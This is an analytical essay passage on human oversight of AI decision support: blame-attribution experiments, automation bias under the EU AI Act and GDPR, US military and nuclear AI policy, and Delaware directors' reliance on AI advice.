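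In every group, a physician who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating. Whether the physician followed or rejected unusual advice made little difference to the rating, especially in the later samples. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the American pattern held up over time, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. The story may exaggerate that penalty because every patient came to harm, so the AI's advice was always wrong when the physician followed it and right when the physician did not.

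*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) examined how blame is shared. Its 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating facts.

| What the AI did | Reviewer's responsibility (1–7) | AI's responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
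| Drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked procedure | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer had less authority in each successive version, so participants may have been matching blame to control. Blame did not match control in Elish's cases, perhaps because early news reports of an accident often leave out what the people involved could do, whereas participants knew exactly what the reviewer could do. Participants in the drone experiment also held the AI as responsible as its developer. Most philosophers hold that only humans can be morally responsible, and blaming the AI does nothing for the people who were harmed.

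### How expected blame encourages agreement

These experiments suggest that a reviewer who wants to avoid blame should usually agree with the machine. The mock-jury figures give a rough idea of how strong the incentive is. Suppose a radiologist faces a 75% chance of losing a lawsuit after wrongly rejecting the AI's answer and a 50% chance after wrongly following it. If *c* is the radiologist's confidence that the AI is wrong, overriding is the safer choice legally only when

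0.50 × *c* > 0.75 × (1 − *c*)

This requires *c* to be above 60%. If both mistakes do equal harm, the patient is better off with an override whenever *c* is above 50%. A radiologist who is 55% sure that the AI is wrong therefore has a personal reason to accept an answer that is probably wrong. With the 52.9% figure for radiologists who read the scan first without AI, the 60% threshold falls to about 51%.

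The calculation assumes that both mistakes are equally likely to lead to a lawsuit, and it combines results from separate experiments. None of those experiments measured whether reviewers change their decisions to avoid blame. The closest field evidence is Albright's bail study, in which judges may have become more lenient because they could point to a tool's advice.

Most governments have a customary response to a fuel shortage, though ministers face no jury and have no standard dose to follow. If the AI recommends that response, a minister who rejects the advice and fails will have to explain why they ignored both custom and the AI. Recording officials' judgement before they see the AI's would give them some protection, as it did the radiologists. This takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026), a health-care management journal. A ministry could also publish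 the system's error rates and investigate wrong approvals of its advice as thoroughly as wrong overrides.

### A division of duties

*Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. That principle can guide how duties are divided before anything goes wrong, although statutes may impose other duties. In the fuel case, suppose an AI-drafted plan relies on a depot that closed in the spring but is still in the official inventory. The minister approves the plan, and the region's ambulances run out of fuel.

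| Party | Main duties | What they might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Keep the inventory current, date each entry and act on corrections | Ignoring the notice that the depot had closed |
| Vendor | Disclose error rates, known weaknesses and updates | Hiding that the software ignores the age of an entry |
| Integrator | Connect the right data, test the system with changed aims and facts, explain its limits and prepare for shutdown | Failing to tell staff that the system does not flag old entries |
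| Analyst | Make an independent estimate, check crucial facts outside the system and report doubts | Having time to call the depot and not doing so |
| Decision-maker | Set the aim and limits, ask what staff have checked and explain the decision publicly | Approving the plan without asking whether anyone had confirmed the stocks |
| Institution | Provide time, staff and authority to object, keep records and compensate people harmed | Setting a deadline that made checking impossible |

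The data owner needs to have a duty to act on corrections because a correct note can sit unused in another system, as it did before the Minab strike. To satisfy the tracing condition, the ministry should also name one person, perhaps the integrator or chief analyst, who understands the system's limits and agrees to answer for that assessment. That person needs the power to delay the system's launch and direct access to the minister.

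Who deserves blame depends on what happened. If the data owner ignored the closure notice and the analyst had a day to call the depot but did not, the two share the blame. If the analyst had only thirty seconds, most of the analyst's share moves to whoever set the deadline. If the integrator warned in writing that the system does not flag old entries and a senior official launched it anyway, the official answers for the launch. Annett and Giordano recommend decision logs that others can audit, and an inquiry would need such a log to tell these cases apart.

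A minister who asked about the stocks and heard from a competent analyst that staff had confirmed them may deserve no blame for the false entry. The minister must still explain the failure to parliament and see that the ministry corrects it. If a flood had destroyed the depot's fuel an hour before the release and no warning could have arrived in time, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the institution would still owe an explanation to the public and help to those harmed.

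## What law and military policy require of the human

Legislation, military orders and company law already impose some of these duties. They mostly require that a capable person be able to step in, but few require anyone to find out how often that person catches a mistake.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and lending. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

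The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the provision on human oversight, which requires providers to build an AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

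For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each performs like the reviewer in the simple model, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 3% of right answers. Two such reviewers working independently would catch 64% of errors and wrongly reject 5.9% of right answers. If missing an error and rejecting a right answer did equal harm, adding the second person would reduce accuracy for any system that is right more than about 89% of the time. The rule makes sense because a false match can do much more harm than a missed one. But EU or national law can waive it for police, border and asylum work, where a false match may deprive someone of their liberty.

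The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a strategic decision whose results take years to appear.

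Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch or how many right answers they wrongly override.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A bank that uses a system already on the market by the relevant date can generally keep using it without meeting the new requirements until the system's design changes significantly.

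A separate duty to train staff already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that organisations previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding.

The Act also leaves out many strategic decisions. Its high-risk list covers software that dispatches ambulances, and it covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not mention petrol. A system that advises a minister on releasing the fuel reserve would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even if ambulances depend on that fuel. The European Commission says that systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are also exempt. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national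 security is hard to separate from ordinary public security.

### Who has to deal with automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They object mainly that the Act places the express duty on the provider, although the bias appears in the deployer's workplace and results partly from the deployer's choices.

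| Cause of automation bias | Who mainly controls it | What the AI Act expressly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the screen and alerts | Provider | Tools that allow effective oversight |
| Instructions and warnings | Provider | Overseers can remain aware of the bias |
| Training | Deployer | "Necessary" competence and training |
| Workload and time per case | Deployer | "Necessary support", with no minimum time |
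| Whether reviewers answer for results | Deployer | Nothing specific |

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control. They call this reading plausible, but the text does not state it explicitly.

They also expect some providers to try to meet the duty by just printing a warning, which they think is not enough because Article 14 demands effective oversight. Experiments on warnings support this view: participants who knew that an AI made mistakes still followed many of its wrong answers.

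Enforcement would be difficult even under the stricter reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad approval cannot show that a reviewer was biased, because unbiased reviewers also make mistakes. Investigators would need a series of decisions or an expensive re-enactment. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. An expert could check what reviewers had learned about the bias, and whether the time stamps on their decisions show signs of inattention.

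The expert may also have no agreed right answer against which to check the reviewer's decision. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a provider treats a hiring system as unfair if any group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepts the list may have trusted the system too much, or may have sensibly discounted a gap of one person. EU discrimination law does not require the reviewer to apply the provider's threshold.

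The Act's attention to a single bias could create the opposite problem, too little trust in the system. A provider that wants to look compliant might fill the screen with warnings that the system's output may be wrong, which would lead reviewers to override more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Overriding right answers would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this harm to keep power with humans.

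A provider can also avoid Article 14 by assessing its own system as posing no significant risk, for example because it only supports an assessment that a person has already completed. Automation bias could still lead that person to change a correct assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to have to check for this before claiming the exception. They also want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including the tendency to distrust algorithms. They expected the standards to be easier to change than the Act. Legislators amended the Act a year later but did not change its wording on automation bias.

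### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on how the organisation actually reaches it. The article allows exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

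A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract.

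Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the court's reasons: a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and treating the score as mere preparation would have let companies get around Article 22. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, under the ruling, the duty to comply falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

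Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make what the GDPR counts as an automated decision. This could happen if a trained loan officer had full power to override the system but never did.

It can be hard to prove that an official draws strongly on a score, because people often agree with a tool even when they haven't seen its recommendation, as the judge did in the Wisconsin bail trial. The best evidence would be the decisions the same officials make when they can't see the score.

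Article 22 would rarely apply to a fuel release, which affects a whole country and does not depend on anyone's personal data. It could apply if the ministry scored individual drivers to decide who received extra petrol and officials nearly always followed the scores.

Article 22 may change. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the European Commission proposed to move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise draft among member states appeared to drop that change. White & Case reported that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in July 2026.

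### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others asked for "meaningful" human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

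1. These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures the public and lets agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise defend.
4. When a tool fails, the blame can fall on the official who was supposed to oversee it.

The EU's data protection supervisor shares part of this concern. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which offers practical guidance rather than legal interpretation, warns that adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and must not become a way to deflect accountability. One of its examples is the algorithm that the British exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change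 the algorithm.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

One could reply that the second premise is too sweeping, because child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores. But those workers had independent information and earlier experience of the job, so their success supports requiring those conditions more than merely requiring a person.

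Laux and Ruschemeier would repair the existing law by treating "effective" in Article 14 as a standard that providers and deployers must meet with evidence. This would bring the Act closer to Green's proposal, although regulators, rather than the public, would apply the test.

Green's test is harder to apply to strategic decisions because they are too rare to produce the evidence it requires. Applied strictly, it would rule out using AI for them. A more workable version would accept results from exercises and routine forecasts, provided the ministry published them and acknowledged that they cover only part of the decision.

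### American military policy

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 binds the armed forces and the officials who develop and buy their weapons. Its January 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, and the directive permits autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. Most new types need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. What counts as appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation, so a gun that defends a ship against missiles can act with less human involvement than a drone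 hunting for vehicles in a town.

The directive does require realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can understand. Trained operators must be able to see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off, which the commander of the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 apparently could not do. These requirements concern whether the weapon and its controls work, and they set no minimum rate at which operators must catch errors.

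The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may find and rank possible targets but attack only those an operator has selected. Because it applies to weapon systems, its most natural reading excludes planning systems such as Maven, which helps staff choose targets that they then assign to separate weapons. At Minab, the missiles flew to coordinates that people had supplied, so the strike could have complied with the directive. Commanders still had a duty under the law of war to verify targets, whatever software they used.

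The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 put more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used it to call for an "AI-first" force and a project to use AI agents in battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The strategy described moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. It also required officials to include a right to "any lawful use" in AI contracts.

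That term conflicted with Anthropic's limits on its model Claude. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported in March 2026 that the company had refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then had the Pentagon label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company. Anthropic sued, while the Pentagon continued to use Claude during a planned six-month phase-out.

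The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military force. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that act without a person. The Pentagon's argument has force because voters cannot remove a company's executives, but Anthropic's does too, since a ban on unreliable uses may be prudent where the law does not address them. In the Iran war, the military was already using Claude to summarise documents in Maven. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered that work, because people approved the targets. The company's limit and the directive both concentrate on the final decision to attack and cover little of the analysis that leads up to it.

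The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that can draw attention to problems but cannot change the law, heard evidence on this gap on 16 September 2026. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed decision support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools and said that experts disagree over whether existing legal mechanisms are sufficient. The witnesses came from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, and included Feldstein, who has criticised the pace of strikes in Iran. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

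*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) covers what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Figures on how often reviewers reject proposed targets, and how often those rejections are correct, would be more useful than a description of the approval process.

### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It does not specify what control requires or give either country a way to inspect the other's systems.

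American legislation is slightly more specific. The defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". That principle covers the steps after a president decides, but the declaration sets no test for the people who take them.

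The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warnings and advice. However, a review states one administration's policy, which a later administration can replace.

The statement and the statute would therefore allow AI to decide whether a satellite has seen a missile, estimate how reliable the warning is, and rank the possible responses. The president would still make the final decision, perhaps within minutes and with no other source of information. In 1983 Petrov doubted a warning before it reached the Soviet leadership, and a government could automate his job under a rule that reserves only the final decision for the leader.

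AI could also make warnings more reliable, for example by recognising sunlight reflected off clouds, so banning it at this stage might increase the danger. A more useful rule would require a second source of evidence that does not pass through the same system, and an officer with the time and authority to report doubt.

### Company directors

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system cannot sit on a board. Directors can still use one, but section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law determines whether they can rely on it as they rely on an expert.

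That section protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care. An AI system is not a person, so a director who asks a chatbot whether to buy a rival has a weak claim to this protection. Directors have a stronger claim if they rely on a finance chief's report that uses AI forecasts, because an officer has presented it and can answer questions about it. Their claim would be weaker if they knew the officer had passed on the AI output without checking it.

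In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court limited how far directors can rely on reports. Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale after a meeting of about two hours, based on a 20-minute oral presentation, without asking how the chief executive arrived at the price. The court found them grossly negligent and wrote that a report deserves "good faith, not blind, reliance". By the same reasoning, a board that receives an AI valuation should ask what data the system used, how well it has performed on similar companies, and who checked the result.

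If the advice is wrong, the company usually bears the loss. Shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf, but Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence, and many do. The exemption does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so directors who knowingly ignored warnings about a system on which the company's safety depended could face greater personal risk than directors who misread a forecast. Whether the company can recover money from the AI vendor depends largely on their contract and on what the vendor promised.

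Nobody routinely checks whether directors can catch an AI system's errors. A court examines their conduct only after someone sues, and it looks mainly at how they reached the decision. Minutes that record the board's questions about the AI's figures, and the answers, would help the directors in such a case, but would not show that the board could have recognised a wrong answer.
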